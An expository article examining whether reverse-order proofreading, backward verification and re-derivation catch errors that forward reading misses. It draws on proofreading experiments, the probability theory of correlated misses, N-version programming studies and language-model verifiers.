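# Does reviewing work in a different order catch errors that forward reading misses?

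## What changing the order of review means

Proofreading means reading a finished text to find and correct its errors, and a common piece of advice is to do it backwards. The usual version, given in the University of Edinburgh's *Proofreading tips* (2025), is to read from the last sentence to the first, one sentence at a time. The argument is that writers know their own work and what comes next in it, and reading out of order disrupts that familiarity. People check calculations in similar ways, by putting the answer back into the problem or by working the problem out again. Developers now build similar checks for AI language models, the systems behind chatbots.

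Writing guides usually give the advice without evidence. Neither Edinburgh's sheet nor the Odegaard Writing and Research Center's *Self-editing and Proofreading* (2026), a University of Washington handout, cites any. The handout recommends reading backwards because it turns attention from meaning to individual words and grammar. According to East Central College's *Proofreading*, errors stand out once a sentence has lost its context. The writing center at the CUNY Graduate Center adds that people read more slowly and deliberately in reverse. These reasons have different practical consequences. If slowness is what helps, a writer could slow down without reading backwards.

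Only a few experiments have tested backward reading, and research on proofreading in general is also thin. In *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) reviewed how features such as line length, type size and word predictability affect proofreaders. They found the literature "very small and limited" and had to rely on studies of ordinary reading.

### Four kinds of changed review

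A forward pass is a review of the work from beginning to end, in the order its author wrote it. People use "a different order" to mean at least four alternatives to this, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A reverse-order pass covers the same material from end to beginning. How much context the reader loses depends on the size of the unit. A reader who goes backwards word by word loses nearly all context, including grammar, while one who goes sentence by sentence keeps each sentence's grammar and loses only the thread of the argument. In a calculation or a proof, the natural unit is the step.

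Reviewers can also reverse the order of separate items in a batch. A teacher with forty exam scripts might start from the bottom of the pile, so that the thirtieth script becomes the eleventh. The teacher still reads each script from top to bottom, but the new order changes how tired the teacher is on reaching it and which scripts the teacher has just read.

Backward verification starts from a final answer and tests whether it satisfies the conditions of the original problem. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way for language models that do mathematics. Depending on the problem, the check may substitute the answer into an equation or test whether it falls in the permitted range. This is useful because it bypasses the intermediate reasoning, which may be long and may be wrong. The bypass is only partial in *BiVerify*, because the model plans the check from the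 problem and the answer alone but still has the first solution in its context when it judges the result.

In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a forward agent (a language model with a set task and access to tools) checks whether each step is sufficient for the next, while a backward agent checks whether the answer meets the conditions that any right answer must meet. Meeting those conditions is not always enough. For example, *x* = 2 satisfies *x*² = 4, but a student who gives only that answer when asked for every solution has left out −2. Zou and colleagues also note that an answer can pass a backward check even if it is incomplete or the reasoning behind it is faulty.

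Re-derivation means producing the result again without using the first attempt, then comparing the two. The second attempt may run in the same direction as the first, so "order" is a loose word for it. Researchers who label the sentences in which language models check themselves make a similar distinction between redoing and testing. The annotation rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguish re-computing an earlier step from checking a result against the problem's constraints, and those in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) mention both comparing with the initial conditions and using alternative methods. Re-computing a step is only a weak form of re-derivation because the earlier result is still in the text the model is working from.

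### The errors that a review may find

Some misspellings produce a string that is not a word, and others produce the wrong word. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, give "trcak" for "track" as an example of a non-word error and "trial" for "trail" as an example of a word error. A reader can catch the first just by noticing that no such word exists. Catching the second requires identifying the word exactly, knowing what it means and using the words around it to judge whether it fits the sentence. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, early experiments consistently found that people catch spelling mistakes inside a word more easily than errors of grammar or meaning that span several words. A word-by-word reverse pass should therefore work well for non-word errors but badly for word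 errors, because it removes the context needed to catch them.

Calculations and arguments add a further type, the error that later steps inherit. Zou and colleagues give a precise account of what a forward check does about it. Write *q* for the problem and *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ for the claims in the solution, in order. Claim *c*ᵢ passes if

*q* ∧ *c*₁ ∧ … ∧ *c*ᵢ₋₁ ⊨ *c*ᵢ

that is, if *c*ᵢ holds in every case in which the problem's conditions and all the earlier claims hold. The check stops at the first claim that fails. Later claims may be perfectly good deductions from it, but they have lost their support, and the first failure is the place to begin the repair.

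Omissions are harder to find because a missing word, condition or case leaves no faulty unit to notice. A checker who inspects the units one at a time may pass them all, whether working forward or backward. To catch an omission, the checker has to compare the work with something outside it, such as the wording of the problem. Zhang and colleagues designed their backward agent partly to catch solutions that look sound step by step but break a constraint or leave out a necessary part of the proof.

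### One solution under each check

Consider a small problem. A shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils, discards 20 pencils and sells the rest at £0.50 less 10%. How much does it receive? A solution reads:

> 12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 20 = 150; 150 × 0.50 = £75. The shop recieves £75 form its sales.

The right answer is £72, because 160 of the 180 pencils remain after the discard and each sells for £0.45. The solution contains a non-word error ("recieves"), a word error ("form"), a multiplication mistake, two later lines that are wrong because of that mistake, and an omission (the discount). The two mathematical mistakes partly cancel, so the solution's answer of £75 is close to £72 and its size gives little sign of an error. Correcting only the multiplication gives £80, and correcting only the discount gives £67.50, both of which are further from £72 than the original answer.

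Word-by-word reversal turns the last sentence into "sales its form £75 recieves shop The". The misspelling "recieves" is as visible as before, perhaps more. But "form" is a real word, and with the words around it out of order, nothing marks it as a mistake. Sentence-by-sentence reversal leaves "£75 form its sales" intact, so an attentive reader can catch the error.

A checker working backwards one step at a time first reads 150 × 0.50 = 75, which is correct arithmetic, then 170 − 20 = 150, also correct, and finally 12 × 15 = 170, which is false. A checker working forwards reads the false line first and treats everything after it as suspect. Both find the error if they test every line. Direction can matter only if it affects the checker's attention, or if the checker tends to trust later lines because the earlier ones looked fine. Neither checker will find the missing discount without going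 back to the question.

Backward verification starts from the £75. At £0.45 each, that sum would pay for 75 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 166.67 pencils. The number of pencils must be whole, so the answer is wrong. The division does not show where the solution went wrong, or that it contains two mistakes. The same test would also miss some wrong answers. If the solver had remembered the discount but kept the bad multiplication, the answer would have been £67.50, the price of exactly 150 pencils. To catch that error, the checker would have to add back the 20 discarded pencils and divide the 170 by 12 boxes, which gives about 14.17 pencils per box instead of 15.

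Re-derivation gives £72, which differs from £75, so at least one of the two attempts is wrong. If the checker also forgets the discount, the second attempt gives £80. The mismatch still shows that there is an error, but replacing £75 with £80 makes the answer worse.

The dangerous case is when both people make the same mistake and no other. Suppose the original solver had multiplied correctly but overlooked the discount and written £80. A checker who also overlooks it will re-derive £80 and report agreement. Backward verification fails in the same way. Dividing £80 by £0.50 gives 160 pencils, adding 20 gives 180, and 180 pencils fill 12 boxes of 15, which matches the problem. The discount is then a shared blind spot, an error that two checks both tend to miss for the same reason, and changing direction does not remove it.

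### How language models read and write

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). In most current models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, a design that *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes as the dominant one. If a model has written "12 × 15 = 170", every later line has 170 among its inputs, so the error can easily carry into the rest of the solution. Diffusion language models, the subject of *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), are one exception. They fill in masked positions in a text, and the tokens already in place can draw on those to either side.

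An ordinary language model cannot check backwards in quite the way a person can, because it processes its input and writes its check from left to right. Someone can rearrange the text beforehand or instruct the model to start from the answer, but neither changes the direction in which the model reads and writes.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these steps a chain of thought and the systems that produce them reasoning systems. It compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while the reasoning system went through the clues line by line, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing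 power when the system runs, but they also give a checker something to inspect.

A verifier is a model, or a prompt to the same model, that judges whether a solution or a step is correct. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes outcome verification, which judges only the final answer, from process verification, which checks the steps. In self-verification, a model criticises its own reasoning without outside feedback. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many candidate solutions or to criticise a solution so that it can be revised. Verifiers, like trusting human readers, can miss errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but flawed solutions easily mislead verifiers because the underlying models learn mostly from solutions that are correct or nearly so.

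### Rival explanations of a gain

If a reader goes through a text forwards, then backwards, and finds errors on the second pass that they missed on the first, the new order may have helped, but so may several other things that changed with it.

The explanation closest to the traditional advice is that reversal removes the context readers use to predict words, so they have to look at what is on the page. Mouthaan and Vitello report that readers spend less time on predictable words and are more likely to predict them from what came before than to read them. But reversal also makes people read more slowly, as the CUNY Graduate Center points out, and slower reading might catch more errors in any direction. Edinburgh's sheet separately suggests moving a ruler down the page line by line, which may slow the reader without changing the order.

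A second reading in the same order will usually find something the first missed, because attention wanders. A fair test of backward reading therefore needs a comparison group that reads forwards twice. But people may read less carefully the second time, which complicates the comparison. In an experiment that Mouthaan and Vitello describe, the experimenters gave this explanation for why readers who had already seen a correct version of a text still missed errors that sounded like the right word.

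Backward verification and re-derivation may add new information as well as change the order of review. The checker who divides £75 by £0.45 found the discount by going back to the problem, which a proofreader who rereads only the solution never does. A language model may also use a calculator or another program. Zou and colleagues give their forward and backward checks the same mathematical tools, so any difference between the two isn't simply due to one having a tool the other lacks. A comparison with a method that has no such tools would be harder to interpret.

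Matched effort, meaning the same time, number of passes or computation for both methods, controls for some of these rival explanations, but not for a change in the reader's caution. A reader who becomes more suspicious will find a larger share of the errors present (the detection rate), but may also wrongly mark a larger share of the correct items as errors (the false alarm rate). Counting only the errors found does not distinguish this reader from one who has become better at spotting errors.

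The remaining explanation is that the two passes may miss different errors, so a backward pass could be worth adding even if it finds no more errors than a forward pass, or fewer. A convenient benchmark is independent detection, in which missing an error on one pass doesn't make missing it on the other more likely. Two checks that tend to miss the same errors catch fewer between them than independent checks would with the same individual detection rates, and the difference can be calculated exactly. For the pencil problem, a careless speller who always remembers discounts may be a more useful second checker than a better mathematician who tends to forget them.

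## The probability theory of a second pass

If two readers each miss 30% of the errors in a text, and their misses are independent, 9% of the errors get past both. Otherwise, the share that gets past both is 9% plus the covariance, which measures how much the two readers tend to miss the same errors.

### The chance that both passes miss

Pick one of the errors at random. Let *X*₁ be 1 if the first pass misses it and 0 if the first pass finds it, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second pass. The averages of *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂. The product *X*₁*X*₂ is 1 only when both passes miss the error, so its average is the share of errors that survive both. Covariance is by definition the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which gives

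P(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂)

The formula applies to two people, one person on two days, or a person and a program. The covariance is zero if the passes detect errors independently, positive if they tend to miss the same errors, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. A similar term limits what one person gains by averaging two guesses.

Two readers who never speak to each other can still have a positive covariance, because some errors are harder to see than others. Write *m*₁(*i*) and *m*₂(*i*) for the chances that the first and second pass miss error *i*. Suppose that on any given error, one reader's luck has no bearing on the other's. Then both miss error *i* with probability *m*₁(*i*) × *m*₂(*i*), and averaging over all the errors gives

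P(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + Cov(*m*₁(*i*), *m*₂(*i*))

where the covariance now runs across the errors. If the first reader missed an error, it is probably a hard one, so the second reader is more likely to miss it too. When the two passes are of the same kind, *m*₁(*i*) and *m*₂(*i*) are equal and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Under these assumptions, repeating the same pass never does better than independence predicts, and it does as well only if every error is equally hard.

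Consider a text with 100 errors and two passes that each find 70 of them on average. If every error has the same 70% chance of being found on each pass, the two passes together find 91 and miss 9.

Now suppose that half the errors are easy, with a 95% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 45% chance, and that the same ones are hard for both passes. Each pass alone still finds 70 of the 100 errors on average. But the first pass leaves an average of 2.5 easy errors and 27.5 hard ones, so the second finds only 14.75 of the remaining 30, for a total of 84.75. The two miss rates, 5% and 55%, are each 25 percentage points from their average, so their variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, which accounts for the extra 6.25 errors missed.

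In a third text, the errors that are hard to catch on the first pass are easy to catch on the second, and vice versa. Every error survives both passes with probability 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, so together the passes catch 97.25% of the errors. The covariance is −0.0625. Each pass catches 70% of the errors in all three texts, so a writer can't tell from that rate alone how much a second pass will add.

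Further passes of the same kind widen the gap. After four passes over the text with easy and hard errors, about 4.6 errors remain, whereas 0.8 would remain if the passes were independent. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* makes a similar comparison with difficulty spread more smoothly, and finds at least 2.5 times as many errors remaining after four passes as a constant detection rate implies. In one plausible case, with an average detection rate of 90%, there were 22 times as many.

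### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Outside an experiment, nobody knows that the text has 100 errors. George Pólya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) gives a way to estimate the total from two readers' lists. Suppose there are *e* errors, and the readers find them with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first finds *a* ≈ *pe* errors and the second finds *b* ≈ *qe*. If they detect errors independently, they have *c* ≈ *pqe* in common. Then

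*ab*/*c* ≈ (*pe* × *qe*)/(*pqe*) = *e*

Subtracting the errors that at least one reader found from the estimated total leaves an estimate of those that neither found, (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. If the readers found no errors in common, the estimate is undefined. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the idea back before Pólya, to a textbook exercise by William Feller and a 1949 paper by Chandra Sekhar and Edward Deming. Demographers use Chandra Sekhar and Deming's version to estimate the number of vital events. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

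Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that under independence the estimate is close to the truth with high probability if the text has enough errors. The guarantee is conservative. If two readers each find 70% of the errors, the text must contain about 46,000 errors to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the truth at least 95% of the time. The usual approximation is more encouraging, giving a standard deviation of about 4 for a text with 100 errors.

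Unequal difficulty is a more serious problem because more data does not cure it. The number of errors in common is really *e* × (*pq* + Cov), so the estimate comes out at *e* × *pq*/(*pq* + Cov). In the three texts it gives the following:

| | Equal difficulty | Same errors hard for both | Opposite errors hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one pass | 91 | 84.75 | 97.25 |
| Found by both passes | 49 | 55.25 | 42.75 |
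| Pólya's estimate of the total | 100 | about 89 | about 115 |
| Estimated to remain | 9 | about 4 | about 17 |
| Actually remaining | 9 | 15.25 | 2.75 |

An editor using the estimate would be most confident about the text in the middle column, which has the most errors left. The editor could not detect this from the counts, because two independent readers who each found 79% of 89 errors would produce the same counts. Telling the two situations apart requires planting known errors or checking the text against a reliable copy. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders, who want to measure how well a round of proofreading has gone, describe the same difficulty on their *Confidence in Page Algorithm* page, noting that some errors are harder to find than others and some proofreaders are better at finding them.

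### Programs that fail together

Much of the theory comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that a few moderately reliable programs could together form one extremely reliable system. The same mathematics applies to two readers, with errors in place of inputs and misses in place of failures.

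Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined a population of programmers writing to one specification and considered the share of their programs that would fail on each input. Even if two programs are drawn independently from this population, the chance that both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that share across inputs. The same applies to two passes over a text when the same errors are hard to catch on both. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

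The variance can matter far more than this when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of the demands made on it. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but in the example they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

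Majority voting has the same weakness. For one plausible distribution of difficulty across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders if the programs failed independently. When more than half the programs in the population fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The same applies to re-deriving an answer several times and taking the most common result.

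Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is difficult under one method may be easy under another, so the variance is replaced by a covariance between two patterns of difficulty. This covariance can be negative, as in the text where the errors that are hard to catch on one pass are easy to catch on the other. In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues reported a positive correlation in one set of experimental programs and a negative one in another, but they called the negative case rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

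### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

The best-known test is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that a shared test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been extensively tested.

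Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, these individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

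About half the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The omission was like the forgotten discount in the pencil problem, and the 200 acceptance tests did not catch it. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so being taught together does not explain the joint failures.

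Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected, as did several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that the testing had been inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

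Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published papers on the rival study contained no test for such shared failures. Knight and Leveson also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, where failure rates were available. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to the reply, that team also rejected independence.

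The replication makes it hard to attribute the result to one group of students. But the programs were small, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. They also did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out in their review that systems that took a majority vote among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some single programs beat some of the voting systems. The cost of extra versions has since fallen. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many versions of a program with language models, so it now matters in practice how much the models' mistakes overlap.

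Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability such software requires. Proofreading is easier to study because readers miss errors often, so an experimenter can plant a hundred errors and count how many are missed on both passes.

### Two methods on the same program

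*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies these models to checking a single program, which is much closer to proofreading. It uses data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained some computer science students to find faults by reading the code and others by running tests, and planted eight faults, all taken from fieldwork at signalling contractors, in each of two programs. The analysis covers 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

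From the share of each group that missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what two rounds of work would leave behind:

| Faults expected to remain | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| After testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| After checking once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| The same, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On both programs, one round of each method caught more faults than two rounds of either. On the second program, the combination also caught more than it would have if the two methods missed faults independently, because the two groups missed different faults. For example, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. Part of the difference came from the labels that encode which way trains may move over a section of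 track. Across the two programs, checkers missed 70% of the faults in code that used these labels, and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

No one in the experiment both checked and tested, so the combined figures are calculated rather than observed. The sample is also small, at eight faults per program. Only the testers could see what the program did when it ran, so the data support adding a different kind of check but are not evidence about reading the same code in a different order.

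The advantage of mixing methods does not depend on a negative covariance. Call the methods A and B and write *m*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *m*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) for their chances of missing fault *i*. The average of (*m*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) − *m*<sub>B</sub>(*i*))² cannot be negative, and expanding the square gives

average of *m*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> ≤ ½ × (average of *m*<sub>A</sub>² + average of *m*<sub>B</sub>²)

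The left side is what remains after one round of each method, and the right side is the average of what remains after two rounds of A and after two rounds of B. So if repeating A works as well as repeating B, using each once beats repeating either, unless each fault is as likely to be missed by A as by B. Littlewood and colleagues prove this result and extend it to more than two methods. When the methods are comparable, it is best to spread the effort among them as evenly as possible.

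If one method is much worse than the other, repeating the better one may catch more errors than using each once. A checker who misses 20% of errors of every sort leaves 4% after checking twice. If the second check instead misses 60% of every sort, 12% remain.

### The comparison that a reverse-order pass needs

In the text with easy and hard errors, a second forward pass finds 14.75 more errors. A trial that compared forward-then-backward reading with a single forward pass would count all of these as benefits of reversal. A fair trial would compare a backward second pass with a forward second pass of equal effort, counting the errors each finds that the first pass missed.

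If people read more slowly in reverse, both groups should get the same amount of time for the second pass. For example, if a reverse-order pass takes thirty minutes and an ordinary rereading takes twenty, the forward group should also spend thirty minutes. This comparison shows which order is the better use of a writer's half hour, but it doesn't fully explain any gain. A reverse-order pass could do better because it finds more errors in general or because it finds different errors from those found by reading forward.

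A third group that reads backwards twice would help to separate these explanations. If reading once in each direction catches more errors than reading twice in either direction, the two directions probably miss different errors. If reading backwards twice catches the most, backward reading may be the better method for that text. The algebra assumes that a pass works equally well whether it comes first or second. This may not hold if readers get tired or bored, so half of the mixed group should read backwards first.

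Suppose a reverse-order pass over the text with easy and hard errors finds 40% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. On its own, it would find 60 errors, ten fewer than a forward pass. But after a forward pass, it would find 23 of the 30 remaining errors, compared with 14.75 for a second forward pass.

Reading backwards word by word probably doesn't have this pattern, because it removes the context needed to catch word errors. Suppose the easy errors are non-word errors and the hard ones are word errors, and a word-by-word reverse pass finds 99% of the first and 5% of the second. With these invented rates, the pass finds fewer than 4 additional errors, compared with almost 15 for a second forward reading. The objection is much weaker for a sentence-by-sentence reverse pass.

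### The price in false alarms

All these totals assume that the reader acts on every alarm from either pass, which also increases the number of false alarms. If each pass wrongly marks 5% of the correct items and the two do so independently, a correct item escapes both with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so the combined false alarm rate is 9.75%. In a 2,000-word text with 100 wrong words, two passes would raise about 185 false alarms, compared with 95 for one pass. In the equal-difficulty case, the second pass would catch 21 more real errors and raise about 90 more false alarms.

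The more often two passes wrongly mark the same words, the closer their combined false-alarm rate is to 5%. If they never do, the rate is 10%. A second pass that differs more from the first may therefore find more new errors but also raise more new false alarms.

An experiment on a second pass therefore needs to report both rates. A reader who marked 30% of the words at random would catch about 9 of the 30 errors left by the first pass, but would also mark about 570 of the 1,900 correct words. Re-derivation can also flag correct work, when a slip in the second attempt makes it disagree with a first answer that was right.

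A reviewer could choose to act only on items that both passes mark. If the passes are independent, this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.25%, or about 5 words in the example, but it also cuts the number of errors caught from 91 to 49. The choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A proofreader who checks each marked word loses a few seconds on a false alarm, while a program that automatically replaces every marked word may introduce a new error.

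## Laboratory studies of why readers miss errors

Errors usually survive proofreading because the reader didn't notice them, rather than because the reader couldn't fix them. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* tested the two problems separately. Twenty-four younger and 24 older people each corrected four passages of about 350 words, with 24 errors in each. Bold italics marked the errors in two of the passages, and the readers had to find the errors themselves in the other two. They fixed 83% of the marked errors and gave a wrong correction for 7%, which implies that they left about 10% unchanged. They fixed only 59% of the unmarked errors and missed 39%. They had seven minutes for each passage, so they probably didn't miss errors because they were rushed.

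Readers corrected 76% of spelling errors, 63% of grammar errors and 39% of errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun", without the markings. Marking raised the correction rate by 37 percentage points for errors of meaning and by 16 for spelling. The older readers matched the younger ones on spelling but did worse on grammar and meaning.

### Expectation and looking

The advice to read backwards is based on the idea that readers see what they expect to see. In 1967 the reading researcher Kenneth Goodman proposed a strong version of this idea, calling reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game" in which skilled readers sample a few visual cues and guess the rest. His theory explained why people keep missing the same misprints when they reread their own papers.

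Huang and Staub (2021) write in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* that half a century of eye-tracking research has gone against this theory. Skilled readers look directly at most words. They skip predictable words more often, but only when they can see the expected word just to the right of where they are looking. They rarely skip a different string of letters in its place.

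Expectation could still affect how carefully people examine a word once they are looking at it. Harris and Perfetti (2016) tested this in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, using a 14-page biography of Al Gore adapted from Wikipedia. It contained 40 misspelled words, each with one wrong vowel that left the pronunciation unchanged. The preceding words made the misspelled word easy to predict in some versions ("solar" before "system") but not in others ("cosmos" before "system"). The wrong vowel fell either in the stressed syllable ("sistem") or in an unstressed one ("systim"), because Harris and Perfetti suspected that how a word sounds in a reader's head affects which letters the reader pays attention to. The text also had ten repeated words and ten missing words, which encouraged people to read for meaning.

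In the first experiment, students looked for errors and also expected questions about the content. The 71 whose results counted caught 85.0% of the misspellings in stressed syllables and 81.2% of those in unstressed ones. Nearly all of that difference came from the predictable words:

| Misspellings caught | Stressed syllable | Unstressed syllable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable word | 84.0% | 76.6% |
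| Unpredictable word | 86.1% | 85.8% |

Readers caught "systim" 86.67% of the time after "solar" and 90.91% of the time after "cosmos". The 71 readers were spread over four versions of the passage, so that difference is about one person and the example only illustrates the effect. The averages over all the words are better evidence, with readers catching about 80% of the errors in predictable words and 86% in unpredictable ones. Harris and Perfetti attribute this to readers identifying a predictable word sooner and then examining it less closely. They say stress on a syllable draws some attention back to it.

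In the second experiment, 52 other students had instructions to find as many errors as possible and not to aim for a deep understanding. They caught 83.5% of the misspellings, almost the same as the 83.1% in the first experiment. Stress no longer had a significant effect, but they still missed more errors in predictable words. In the third, the students thought the study was about comprehension, and the instructions ended with a request to circle any typos. The 49 who circled anything caught 71%, though some may have noticed errors without marking them. They again missed more errors in predictable words. This effect was consistent across readers in all three experiments but clearly consistent across words only in the first, so another set of words might give a different result.

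The second experiment is the most relevant to reading backwards. Telling people to prioritize finding errors over understanding the text did not help them find more misspellings, and they still missed more of them in predictable words. If people cannot ignore context at will, rearranging the text might reduce its influence. But the possible gain on misspellings looks modest. People would find about six more of every 100 misspellings in predictable words if they caught them as often as they do in unpredictable words.

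Some errors are also hard to see for reasons unrelated to context. Schotter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that readers catch fewer misspellings of common words, such as "grean" for "green", than of rare ones, such as "sleat" for "sleet". Reading the sentence backwards doesn't make "grean" look any less like "green".

### How the eyes move during proofreading

Schotter and colleagues tracked people's eye movements to find out how proofreading differs from reading for comprehension. In each of two experiments, 48 people read sentences for comprehension and then proofread others. The first group looked for misspellings that were not real words, and the second looked for misspellings that were, such as "trial" for "trail" in "The runners trained for the marathon on the trial behind the high school."

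Many of the sentences had no errors, so the same kind of sentence could be compared under both tasks. In some of these, one word was varied to be either predictable or unpredictable. For example, a gardener might go outside to pull up "the weeds" or "the roses". The table gives the results. Total viewing time includes any later return to the word.

| | Looking for non-word errors | Looking for word errors |
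|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 89% | 81% |
| Words per minute, reading for meaning | 327 | 304 |
| Words per minute, proofreading | 299 | 226 |
| Extra viewing time on an unpredictable word, reading for meaning | 22 ms | 21 ms |
| Extra viewing time on an unpredictable word, proofreading | 17 ms | 75 ms |

Both groups slowed down more for rare words when proofreading than when reading for meaning. Only the people looking for word errors also slowed down more for unpredictable words, mainly when they came back to a word after first passing it. They may have done so because readers hesitate to reject an error such as "trial" until they have seen what comes next. These results suggest that proofreading is not simply more careful reading, which should have increased every influence on reading time in both groups.

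The same difference appeared on the errors themselves. People looked at non-word errors for longer than word errors on first reaching them (375 milliseconds against 330), but spent more time on word errors in total (710 milliseconds against 513). They went back to 46% of the word errors and 28% of the non-word errors. Someone reading backwards word by word cannot reread in this way, because they are not following a sentence.

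People looking for non-word errors still used the context, though they could in principle have ignored it. They spent less time on predictable words, by about as much as in ordinary reading. Harris and Perfetti likewise found that this predictability effect persisted when they told people to concentrate on errors.

The experiments were simpler than real proofreading because participants in each group knew which kind of error to expect and learned after every sentence whether they had judged it correctly. Someone checking a report has to look for both kinds of error at once, and a method that suits one may not suit the other.

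### Repeated, missing and swapped words

Readers can miss errors that involve no misspelled or wrong word, such as a repeated or missing "the". Huang and Staub describe an experiment from their own laboratory in which people read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet", sometimes with a word repeated or left out. After a third of the sentences, the researchers asked whether anything had been wrong. After the rest, they asked ordinary comprehension questions so that the experiment would not feel like a proofreading test. People noticed a repeated noun ("swing swing") about 90% of the time, a missing "the" 67% of the time and a repeated "the" only 46% of the time. In very similar experiments, they noticed about 86% of swaps between neighboring words.

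Even when people looked at both copies of a repeated "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. Reading slowly did not ensure detection either. Seventeen children aged seven and eight read much more slowly than the adults and often looked at both copies, yet they reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the" and 17% of the correct sentences, so they were not detecting the repetition at all. Among adults, slower readers did slightly better. Reading time had a correlation of 0.26 with detection of a repeated "the" (not quite statistically significant) and 0.34 with detection of swapped words, so differences in speed account for roughly 7% to 12% of the variation in detection between people. This is weak support for the idea that backward reading works because it is slow, although none of these experiments compared the same person reading at normal and slower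 speeds.

Wandering attention explains some misses. An eye-tracking study of longer stories found signs of mindless reading just before errors that readers missed. Those errors were glaring, such as two words swapped between opposite ends of a sentence. But people miss a repeated "the" even when they are paying attention and reading one sentence at a time.

Huang and Staub favor an explanation known as the noisy-channel account. It treats a sentence as a message that may have been corrupted on its way to the reader, by a slip of the writer's or by the reader's own eyes. The reader works out what the writer probably meant, combining two considerations:

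P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone would intend a given sentence. The second is the probability that this sentence would be changed into what the reader perceived. Readers should overlook an error when the sentence containing it is close to a sensible one and a common slip would explain the difference.

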